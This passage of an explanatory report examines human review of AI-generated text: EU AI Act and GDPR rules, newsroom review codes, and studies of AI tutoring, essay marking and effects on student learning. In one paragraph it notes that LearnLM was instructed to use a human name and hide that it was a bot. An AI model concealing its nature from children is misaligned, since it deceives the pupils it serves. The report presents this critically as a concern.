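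A benefits office in an EU country would therefore have to apply the test to a web page about overpayments, but not to a letter demanding £630 from one claimant. The test also would not cover a chatbot's answer like the one over which Air Canada lost its case. This fits the article's purpose of stopping AI-generated text from misleading the public about its origin. But the law is much less exact about a letter that only its recipient will see than about texts that many people can read and challenge. An office could still choose to apply the same test to its letters.

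Human review also matters under another part of Article 50, which requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, the Commission's position is that services mixing AI and human replies should disclose the AI unless a person has properly reviewed the reply and sent it as the customer's main contact. An employee in a live chat who reads and corrects each draft could meet that condition, but one who forwards drafts unread could not.

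### What an overseer must be able to do

A letter that contains a decision about someone may come under Article 14 of the AI Act, which deals with high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows, the supplier must provide the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do certain things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

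- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

Article 14 concerns what people are able to do with the system, whereas Article 50(4) depends on how somebody handled a particular text. An office could give its clerks a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and an "Override" button, and they could still approve every letter unread. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak defence, since flawed advice lowered the scores of even the trained doctors in Lahore.

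Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second person who just countersigns the first one's decision doesn't satisfy this rule. The article sets a number of reviewers only for these systems, and a benefits office would have no such duty.

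These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that installs its software before December 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

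The same amendments softened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who used AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support their learning.

### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions for contracts, for decisions that a law authorises and for people who have given explicit consent. Even then, people generally keep some protection, such as the right to ask for a human to intervene and to contest the result. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions.

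The article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European privacy regulators have advised that a token human gesture doesn't count as review, so a clerk's click may not be enough to take an office's letters outside the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. British statute now sets a similar test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

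In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a loan. This was so even though the lender's staff were still involved. A court might reason in the same way about an AI-drafted refusal letter that clerks almost always approve, although the case concerned scores, not letters. If so, the high approval rate could be used as evidence against the office.

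The wording of Article 22 may change. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, and EDRi objected that they would weaken the article's prohibition. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appears to have removed that change from an early compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that negotiations with the European Parliament would follow. The existing article applies until those negotiations finish.

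### Does the law improve the text or just move the blame?

All these rules depend on a person being able to do the checking the law requires. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputed that people can do this in his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and compared the tasks they gave people with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight the policies call for. He considers a ban on "solely" automated decisions especially weak, because an agency can satisfy it by adding a person who changes nothing.

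Green also argued that such policies do harm. The promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the agency can point to that oversight when anyone objects. When the algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

Passi and Singh borrowed the term "moral crumple zone" from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who coined it for people in that employee's position. They shield the technology and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver in a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly with confusing instruments,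 and automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. Accounts that blame only the pilots leave out the people whose design choices put them in that situation.

Something similar could happen in a benefits office. Suppose the supplier's manual tells a clerk to check every figure against the file, but the office expects the clerk to approve 200 letters in four hours, or one every 72 seconds. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking all 200 would take about 33 hours. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely the overseer followed the supplier's instructions will matter after a harmful failure. If a letter with an error goes out, the supplier can cite the manual, and the office can blame the clerk who approved the letter.

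Defenders of these rules reply that unless a named person answers for a text, nobody has much reason to spend ten minutes checking it or to ask for more staff. This is a fair point, and it doesn't contradict Green, whose main evidence is about what people are able to do, not what they are willing to do. But a stronger motive doesn't help a clerk who has 72 seconds. Lawyers answer personally for what they file, and hundreds have filed fabricated citations even since courts began to punish them for it.

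The reply is much more convincing if the responsible person also has the control that Mao and colleagues call for. An editor, for example, can hire another checker, publish less or stop using the model. Article 50(4) partly meets this condition, because the Commission treats the company that uses the AI system, not its individual employees, as the party that must comply and can be fined. The company remains that party when it brings in freelancers who work under its control.

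However, a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency, and has no say over whether or how the agency uses AI, doesn't count as the system's user. A publisher that bought a finished supplement, as newspapers did with the summer reading guide full of invented books, might argue that it isn't the user either. If that argument were accepted, publishers would have a reason not to ask how their suppliers work.

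Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine the case. This fits well with naming a responsible person. For example, the manager who signs the contract for letter-writing software could be required to show what share of the software's errors the clerks catch before the letters go out, and to answer for that figure afterwards.

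### What newsrooms promise

Newsrooms were already promising human review before Article 50(4) took effect. In Germany, almost all publishers, broadcasters and journalists have committed to a human in the loop in their codes of conduct, according to *KI im Mediensektor* (2026). In *Human in the loop*, an August article for the German media-criticism site Übermedien, Horn (2026) compared the rules and found that hardly any organisation had written down what the promise means.

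In January 2026, Germany's public broadcasters agreed on a two-page joint code that places editorial responsibility with people, not the system. The Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* requires final approval in the newsroom for its journalism. Neither the code nor the newspaper's rule specifies who checks what, when, or against which sources. The Swiss publisher CH Media (2025) has a similarly general rule that a human is always responsible for journalistic output.

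The German news agency dpa's public rule is just as brief, but its internal guide, which Horn obtained, is much better. It lists the permitted tools and what staff may use them for, and explains the steps of a check with an example. It also requires the person who was responsible for the original text to check the AI version, which is the arrangement that made checking quick in Bergen.

Other newsrooms may also have detailed internal guides, so readers can't tell from the public codes how good their checks are. Horn's cautionary example is Upday, a news service from the publisher Axel Springer. He accuses Upday of copying other media without credit, distorting details and taking quotations out of context. Axel Springer had said that 30 employees from its newsrooms looked after the service.

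Horn also worries about the old newsroom rule that a second person must read every text before publication. An editor can ask a reporter where a claim came from and whether the other side has replied. Putting such questions to a model produces a polite, immediate answer, but that answer is more generated text, not a memory of doing the research. If only one journalist checks a model's article before publication, newsroom staff may feel that it has had both a writer and an editor, even though no second person has read it.

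Media companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice may rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Other signatories must have a policy for review before publication, identify who holds editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures they use. They don't have to document the review of each text.

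There are good reasons for this leniency. Keeping records of every editorial decision would burden small publishers, and a government that could demand those records might learn about journalists' sources. But the leniency is in tension with the guidelines, under which having a policy doesn't prove that anybody reviewed a text. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that signing the code doesn't guarantee compliance either. A publisher that followed the code but kept no records of its reviews could struggle to answer a regulator's questions about a false article.

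Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, took part in the working groups for the code and doubts that the exception will work well in practice. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she said in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders and experts. Limiting how much reviewers have to check helps them more than adding another sentence about responsibility. Scroll, an Indian news site included in the interviews, set such a limit because its staff were growing tired of checking AI-assisted work so closely.

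### Evidence that a review took place

The checklist below combines the Commission's test, the rules on automated decisions and the evidence about how reviewers behave, and no single law requires all of it. For a short, frequent text such as a storm warning, software could record most of the items, for example by having the forecaster confirm the region and wind speed separately. For a letter that takes money from someone, the clerk's own notes are worth the extra minutes.

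| What the organisation must show | Useful evidence | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Which version the person reviewed | The AI draft, the approved text and the released text, with times, so that any later AI change is visible | A copy of the final text |
| That the reviewer was competent and free to refuse | The reviewer's name, relevant experience and written authority to change or stop the text | A job title or a training certificate |
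| That the reviewer examined the substance | A line for each important claim, with the source and the result of the check | An approval click, or a long time with the text open |
| That there was time to do it | The number of texts per reviewer per shift, beside the measured time for a proper check | A policy that tells staff to check carefully |
| That review changes texts when it should | Rejections and substantive corrections, with reasons | A count of edits, which may be only spelling |
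| That reviewers notice errors | Recent results from seeded errors, separately for the most serious kinds | Reviewers' own opinion that the system is safe |
| Who answers for the text | A named person or company with public contact details and control over staffing and software | The name of the clerk who pressed the button |
| For a decision about a person, that a human really made it | Proof that the reviewer had the whole file, figures on how often reviewers depart from the draft, and a working way to contest the decision | A signature at the bottom of the letter |

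## Teachers supervising machine tutoring and marking

A teacher who approves a machine-written reply to a pupil does much the same job as the benefits clerk, but usually knows the recipient and can often correct a mistake in the next lesson. However, 30 pupils can ask more questions in an hour than one teacher can answer. A school that buys tutoring or marking software therefore has to choose whether the model works alone, a teacher approves each message or mark before the pupil sees it, or the teacher does the work with suggestions from the model.

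### The LearnLM trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomised trial of the second arrangement by Google and Eedi, a British maths platform. In May and June 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools used Eedi in their ordinary maths lessons. Eedi asks multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a known misunderstanding. For 91 pupils, a wrong answer to the first question in a unit brought up a pre-written hint about that misunderstanding. For the other 74, it opened an online chat with a tutor.

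The software then randomly assigned the tutor in each session to write the messages alone or to supervise LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. In supervised sessions LearnLM drafted each message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and they were told to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own.

They sent 74.4 per cent of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and another 2 per cent with only one or two characters changed, usually to remove an emoji. When they did edit or rewrite a draft, it was mainly for one of three reasons:

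- In 44.3 per cent of edits they changed the pace, typically to let a pupil who had the right answer move on.
- In 33.6 per cent they made the facts or context clearer.
- In 19.5 per cent they changed the tone.

The tutors later found no harmful content and only five factual errors, which Google and Eedi give as 0.1 per cent of all drafts. In one, a pupil had called an event with a probability of 0.9 "impossible", and LearnLM replied as if the pupil had said "certain". But the tutors looked for errors only in the 926 drafts they had changed during the trial, so the count leaves out errors in drafts they approved unchanged. If they noticed only a third of the errors, as the doctors did in Biro and colleagues' experiment, there were about 15, which would still be a low rate at 0.4 per cent of all drafts.

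The table shows how pupils did after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier results.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one later answer in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

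On the first two measures, both kinds of tutoring clearly beat hints and did about equally well. On the third, which tests whether learning transfers to a new topic, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM session than after one with a human tutor alone. Google and Eedi call this "a clear advantage", which is too strong because the 95 per cent interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the true difference could be zero or slightly in the human tutors' favour. They estimate a 93.6 per cent probability that LearnLM sessions were better, which is promising. But the comparison is based on 704 sessions with at most 74 pupils, and it measures transfer with a single multiple-choice question answered on the same day.

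### Did the pupils need the tutors?

No pupils used LearnLM without a tutor, so the trial can't show whether supervision was necessary or whether the tutors' changes helped. All five tutors interviewed said that LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One described it drafting messages that told pupils to dig deeper into an answer when all they wanted to know was "Can I go now?" In one session, LearnLM drafted a question asking a pupil to explain a correct answer, and the tutor replaced it with the explanation. The tutor may have kept a bored pupil working, or may have done the pupil's thinking for them.

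To settle the question, the researchers would have had to assign some sessions at random to LearnLM alone. Comparing sessions with many edits to sessions with few wouldn't be enough, since tutors presumably made the most edits when pupils were struggling.

The tutors added some knowledge that the software lacked. They greeted pupils they had helped before, whereas LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, though a developer could add one. The tutors also learned from LearnLM's drafts. One said she used to try to identify a pupil's misunderstanding herself, whereas the drafts instead contained questions about why the pupil had chosen that answer. This is some evidence for the third arrangement, in which the teacher writes and the model suggests, although the trial didn't test that either.

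The missing comparison matters because supervision is nearly all of the cost. In an informal simulation after the trial, six tutors held conversations with colleagues who played pupils. With LearnLM's drafts they could manage 3.5 conversations at once instead of 2.3, but each conversation took longer (5.1 minutes against 3.9). Google and Eedi estimate that a session cost just under £1 with a tutor alone and 86p with LearnLM and a supervising tutor, of which the model accounted for less than half a penny. A school using LearnLM would therefore save about 14 per cent if a tutor approved every message, and almost the whole cost if no one did.

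Since most of the edits concerned patience and tone, a school might let the model tutor alone and alert a teacher when a pupil's replies become short or annoyed. That would put the teacher on the loop. It seems reasonable to test this in maths, but it is less obviously suitable for history or literature. LearnLM was given the correct answer and an explanation of the pupil's likely misunderstanding, and Google and Eedi accept that their results provide little evidence about subjects without such answers. The school would also have to change LearnLM's instructions, which told it to use a human name and not to reveal that it was a bot. In the trial, the pupils knew that their tutors might use AI and a real tutor approved every message, but without the tutor the model would be deceiving children.

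### The algebra hints of 2022

Three years before the trial, models made too many mistakes to be left unsupervised with a maths class. Pardos and Bhandari (2023), in *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints*, asked the December 2022 version of ChatGPT to solve 40 algebra problems, and planned to use its solutions as hints. They rejected 12 of the 40, all for a wrong answer or wrong working. Checking all 40 took 18 minutes 42 seconds, or about 28 seconds per hint and 40 seconds per usable hint.

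They then tested the hints on 77 adults recruited online. In elementary algebra, scores rose by 25 percentage points with hints written by human tutors and by 11 with ChatGPT's. The gap was larger in intermediate algebra, but the people who got ChatGPT's hints had started at 80 per cent, so they had little room to improve. The tutors' hints also broke each problem into small steps, whereas ChatGPT's gave the whole solution, so the format may explain part of the gap.

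Later models removed most of this disadvantage. The LearnLM paper cites a 2024 follow-up in which the same two researchers found that students learned as much from ChatGPT's help as from human tutors' help. ChatGPT gave 12 bad hints in 40, while LearnLM made five known errors in 3,617 drafts, but this comparison exaggerates the progress because ChatGPT had to solve the problems and LearnLM was given the answers. Still, school algebra is easy for current models, and a teacher who checks only the calculations in a tutoring message will rarely find anything to correct.

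### How closely models and teachers agree on marks

Marking is harder to judge, because competent teachers often disagree about what an essay deserves. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two markers give identical marks and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. A two-mark disagreement counts four times as much as a one-mark disagreement.

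*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) reports the most favourable recent results. It uses 32,534 answers from mock versions of GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England sit at about 16. Two examiners had independently marked each answer. In English, the examiners' agreement with each other was 0.65, while the best model's average agreement with them was 0.75. The best models were also slightly ahead in maths (0.86 against 0.84) and science (0.74 against 0.69). A model can agree with examiners more than they agree with each other if it makes fewer random slips than they do. However, the English result rests on only eight questions, and all three researchers work for Medly AI, the company that runs the mock exams.

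In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) got worse results with 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, marked from 1 to 6. They tried 18 open-weight models, which a school could run without sending pupils' work to an outside company. The best reached 0.60, below the 0.70 usually required for automated marking. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75, about the same as two human markers, but it marked only 50 of the essays, and the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

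All the open-weight models clustered their marks near the middle of the scale. Essays that human markers gave a 6 received 4.0 on average, and those they gave a 1 received 2.15. The models also gave less credit for length than the human markers did, so they tended to under-mark the longest essays and over-mark the shortest. Rangel and Davalos fitted a formula that used only word count to 100 human-marked essays, and it agreed with the human markers better than any of the 18 models did. This may be as much the fault of the human markers as of the models. Combining the three best models with essay length raised agreement to 0.76, but pupils who discovered the formula would have a reason to pad their essays.

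The same bunching appears in universities. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On average, work that had earned less than 50 per cent got about 12 points too many, and first-class work got about 12 too few. Giving the models the full marking criteria didn't help, and neither did telling them to spread their marks out. The best agreement was 0.62 at Cambridge but only 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, so a successful test at one institution is weak evidence about another. Some of the apparent error probably comes from the human marks, since each assignment had a single official mark, and Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between pairs of human markers in psychology ranging from 0.47 to 0.93.

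Detailed mark schemes and trained examiners may explain why the GCSE results are so much better, but nobody has tested this directly. A school should have some of its own essays marked by both a teacher and the machine before it relies on any of these figures.

A check of machine marking should also use more than one statistic. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent's marks for handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with the human marker's, so the two ranked students in almost the same order. But the agent's marks were 0.68 higher on average, enough to pass a student who deserved 49.5 when the pass mark was 50. A constant error like this is easy to subtract, but marks bunched too closely together are much harder to correct, because stretching them apart also enlarges their random errors.

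### When teachers see the machine's mark first

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct such errors in a study of 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of work marked 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the mark either to a colleague or to an AI system. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, for which the fair mark was 8, and others saw work with only one, for which it was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

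When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair mark was 22 per cent larger with the AI label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence.

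The error that remained under either label matters more than the label itself. The first mark was three points out, and teachers corrected only about half of that, even though the list practically gave them the answer. This looks like anchoring, but the experiment can't show how much the first mark influenced teachers, because all of them saw one. Each teacher also marked only one exercise, and no real pupil was affected.

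Together with the bunching, this result is bad for strong pupils. Models tend to mark the best work too low, and teachers seem least likely to correct an AI's mark when it is too low. A teacher who reviews every essay with the machine's mark beside it may therefore leave the best writers under-marked while believing that each mark has been properly checked.

### Comments, and errors that stay on the record

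Mistakes in written comments usually do less harm than mistakes in marks, because pupils can question a comment and teachers can correct it. In the pilot described in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), pupils went to their teachers to ask whether the AI's grade was accurate and what it meant. One teacher compared the tool to a new teaching assistant whose quick comments let pupils improve their work at once. The teacher still reviewed the work and decided the final grades. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course in which AI feedback led to better second drafts.

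Bias in comments is harder to spot. FutureEd describes a study led by Mei Tan at Stanford in which models gave some groups of students more praise and less criticism than others for identical essays. Students who get less criticism may never learn what was wrong with their work. As with the software that ranked crime reports, a school would have to compare many cases to see the pattern. The school should also withhold students' names and backgrounds unless the model needs them.

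Errors matter most when they enter a pupil's record and push the pupil across a boundary, such as a pass mark or the cut-off for a higher class. Errors that repeat in the same direction are also serious. If ten teachers each mark one of a pupil's essays, a two-point mistake by one of them changes the average by only 0.2. If one model marks all ten and undervalues that pupil's style by two points every time, the average is wrong by two points. Running the model again won't help, since Corsi and colleagues found that their models gave almost the same marks each time.

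It therefore makes sense to start with practice work that doesn't count towards a grade, which teachers call "formative". Jisc, which supports digital technology in British colleges and universities, titled its advice from a year-long trial of AI marking *Formative First* (2026). But according to Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026), the first results suggest that keeping academics in charge of the marking may save them no time in the long run.

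### A class set of 30 essays

Suppose a teacher has 30 essays to mark on a scale of 1 to 6, and a mark of 4 or more puts a pupil in the higher set next year. Judging an essay takes six minutes and writing comments takes four, so marking all 30 by hand takes five hours. If a model marks every essay and drafts the comments, the teacher still needs six minutes to judge each essay but only one to read the comments.

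The model's marks are wrong by two points on three of the 30 essays. This is about the usual rate in Rangel and Davalos's test, where the median model was at least two points out on 9 per cent of essays. The model gives Amira's long essay a 3 instead of the 5 it deserves, Ben's long essay a 2 instead of a 4, and Chloe's very short essay a 3 instead of a 1. It gives 19 of the essays a 3 or a 4, which the school treats as borderline.

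| What the teacher reads | Essays | Time | Serious errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30 | 3 h 30 min | All three |
| Borderline marks | 19 | 2 h 13 min | Amira's and Chloe's |
| A random sample | 6 | 42 min | An even chance of finding none |
| The five longest and five shortest | 10 | 1 h 10 min | All three, if length is a good guide |

Full review works well only if the software hides the machine's mark until the teacher has chosen their own. If the teacher sees the machine's mark first and corrects half of each error, roughly as the Greek teachers did, Amira gets a 4, Ben a 3 and Chloe a 2, and Ben still misses the higher set. Hiding the mark takes no extra time in this example. When the two marks differ, the teacher should reread the essay before changing anything, because people in the heart-sounds experiment abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones.

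Reviewing borderline marks saves less time than one might expect, because models give so many essays middle marks. But it covers every one-point error that would put a pupil in the wrong set, since the model's mark is then a 3 or a 4. Such errors are common. In Rangel and Davalos's test, the models gave exactly the human mark to fewer than half of the essays. The review would miss Ben's essay, though, because its mark of 2 looks safely below the boundary.

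A random sample of six essays is too small to protect individual pupils, as the earlier sampling arithmetic suggests, though it might reveal that the model is far too harsh on the whole class. Sampling is more useful with a whole year group. If a school has 240 essays, its teachers could mark 25 of them without the model in two and a half hours and use those marks to adjust the model's marks on the rest. In Rangel and Davalos's test, 25 human-marked essays were enough to raise agreement to 0.72, using the three best models and essay length. In a single class of 30, marking 25 essays would leave only five for the model, so the teacher might as well mark them all.

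Reading the longest and shortest essays probably works better in this example than it would in practice, because the example follows the pattern that Rangel and Davalos found, and some real errors will be in essays of ordinary length. A teacher could read the longest and shortest essays as well as the borderline ones, which would probably mean reading about 22 essays and take about half as long as marking every essay by hand. That seems a fair compromise when marks decide which set a pupil is placed in, while a small sample is enough for practice essays.

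Asking a second model to pick out the doubtful essays is unlikely to help. Corsi and colleagues' three models all erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The models' stated confidence was no guide to which essays were doubtful either.

### Who should decide the mark

Some teachers think that a person should decide every mark. *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, written by a teacher for EdSurge, argues that somebody must be accountable for each grade, and notes that New York City's guidance for public schools forbids using AI to replace educators' decisions. Many of the Greek teachers had a different reason. Of those who added reservations about AI marking, three in four worried that it would ignore a pupil's circumstances, such as illness, a learning difficulty or abuse at home. One teacher asked how to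 grade a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year.

These are strong reasons for a teacher to decide what happens to a pupil, but weaker reasons for the teacher to set every mark. A school could record the mark an essay deserves and let the teacher decide separately whether the pupil moves up.

The opposite position is that models should do the routine tutoring and marking, leaving teachers free for motivation, care and disputed cases. LearnLM's results give this some support, since the tutors spent much of their effort on pupils' patience and very little on errors. Some teachers in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) valued the time instant feedback gave them for other teaching decisions, although all of them kept the final say over grades. They also often had to explain the AI's marks, especially when a pupil got friendly comments and a low grade.

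Teachers who review only disputed marks may miss errors, because pupils with wrong marks don't always complain. Amira might challenge her 3, particularly if her parents are confident with schools, but Ben may believe that his essay was poor. Chloe has no reason to question a mark that is too high, and her teacher may not find out that she can hardly write a paragraph. Reading pupils' work also helps teachers discover who needs motivation and care. A school that hands over most of its marking should still have teachers regularly read something by every pupil, even when nobody has disputed a mark.

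## What students lose or learn when a machine can write the whole assignment

A teacher can tell that Ben's essay deserves a 4 partly because teachers have written many essays themselves and know where they go wrong. When Ben leaves school, he may well get a job checking machine-written letters or reports, which will take the same kind of judgement. He was supposed to learn it by writing essays, but a chatbot can now write them for him. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to anyone who learns a new task with AI.

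Hamsa Bastani, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may not "build those fundamental skills to be able to use these tools effectively". She was describing the results of an experiment in Turkey that tested what pupils could do after they lost access to AI.

### Full answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of two versions of a chatbot at a large secondary school. The trial ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes, and included four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave teacher-designed hints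 instead of full solutions. The rest had no AI. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base got grades 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor got grades 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group's grades were 17 per cent lower than those of pupils who had never had AI, and the GPT Tutor group's were about the same.

The GPT Tutor result is just as important for teachers as the harm done by GPT Base, which is what people usually cite this trial for. Pupils who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice grades but learned no more than pupils who had worked alone. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both chatbots were a great success.

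GPT-4 made mistakes in maths, and a pupil who copies a wrong method may learn it. To rule out such mistakes as the cause of any harm, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave a newer model, GPT-5, the correct solution to every problem in advance. They paid adults online to solve fraction problems, some with the AI in a sidebar, then took it away without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of those three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked alone. However, the team had excluded anyone who solved very few practice problems, and the AI helped weaker people avoid exclusion. A second experiment with 585 people corrected this flaw and found a smaller gap, with AI users solving 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent.

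Liu and colleagues also found that people gave up more often after losing the AI. In the first experiment, those who lost it skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, compared with 11 per cent for people who had worked alone. In the second, the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants lost nothing by skipping a problem, unlike pupils in an exam.

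In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the group that never had it, although both had practised without help. The participants chose how to use the AI, and more able or more determined people probably chose differently, so how they used it can't explain the whole difference in scores.

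### Two experiments with essays

Essays are harder to study because they have no answer key. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) measured students' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. As Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* explains, 54 students around Boston had 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question such as whether we should always think before we speak. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could search with Google, and the rest had no tools. After three essays, 18 students from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped conditions.

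Students in the ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them, perhaps because they hadn't written the sentences. When they later wrote without tools, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of students who had done so from the start.

The study attracted a lot of attention, and Nataliya Kosmyna herself warned against reading too much into it. It did not show "dumbness in the brain", and greater brain connectivity can be a sign of inefficient thinking or overload as well as engagement. The final essay is the most relevant to learning, but only 18 people wrote one, on a topic they had already covered. The former ChatGPT users were also writing without help for the first time in the study, while the students they were compared with had practised.

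In *Comment on*, a critique of the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. They object that the team limited its main brain analysis to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining how it chose them, and that different parts of the paper describe one result about quoting in opposite ways. They also point out that the Google group could quote their essays as well as the group with no tools, which fits poorly with the idea that any outside help builds up a "cognitive debt". Mitchell and colleagues cite the brain study as initial evidence that AI weakens the people who oversee it, but the study can't support much of that argument.

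In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) measured what students knew and got a more encouraging result. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Roughly half could use AI, and about 70 per cent of those did. Everyone took a test without AI straight afterwards. A week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

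Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3 per cent. Some students broke the rules on that test, more often in the AI group, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group scored 3.9 points higher on a second test and wrote slightly better essays, but chance could explain either difference. Students without AI greatly overestimated its benefit, guessing that it would have raised their second score by 25.5 points.

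The results also seem to depend on what students used AI for. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays (by 1.5 standard deviations) than the group without AI. A week later, when they wrote without AI, their essays were slightly worse than that group's. Students who used it mainly for explanations kept a modest advantage in the tests. This fits the Turkish results, but only 9 per cent of the AI users, about six people, used it purely to do the writing.

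AI may have looked better here than in Turkey because of how students spent their time. In the laboratory, students with and without AI worked for about the same time, but those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. A student at home who saves half an hour can stop working. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn that their result doesn't mean that widespread use of AI will increase learning.

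### What happens at home

Records from ALEKS, an online maths platform, suggest that many students stop working through problems themselves when a chatbot can do it for them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of problem over ten years. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot within seconds, but to answer a graph problem they have to read and move a graph on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 per cent for high-school students and 9 per cent for middle-school students, with no detectable change for ten-year-olds.

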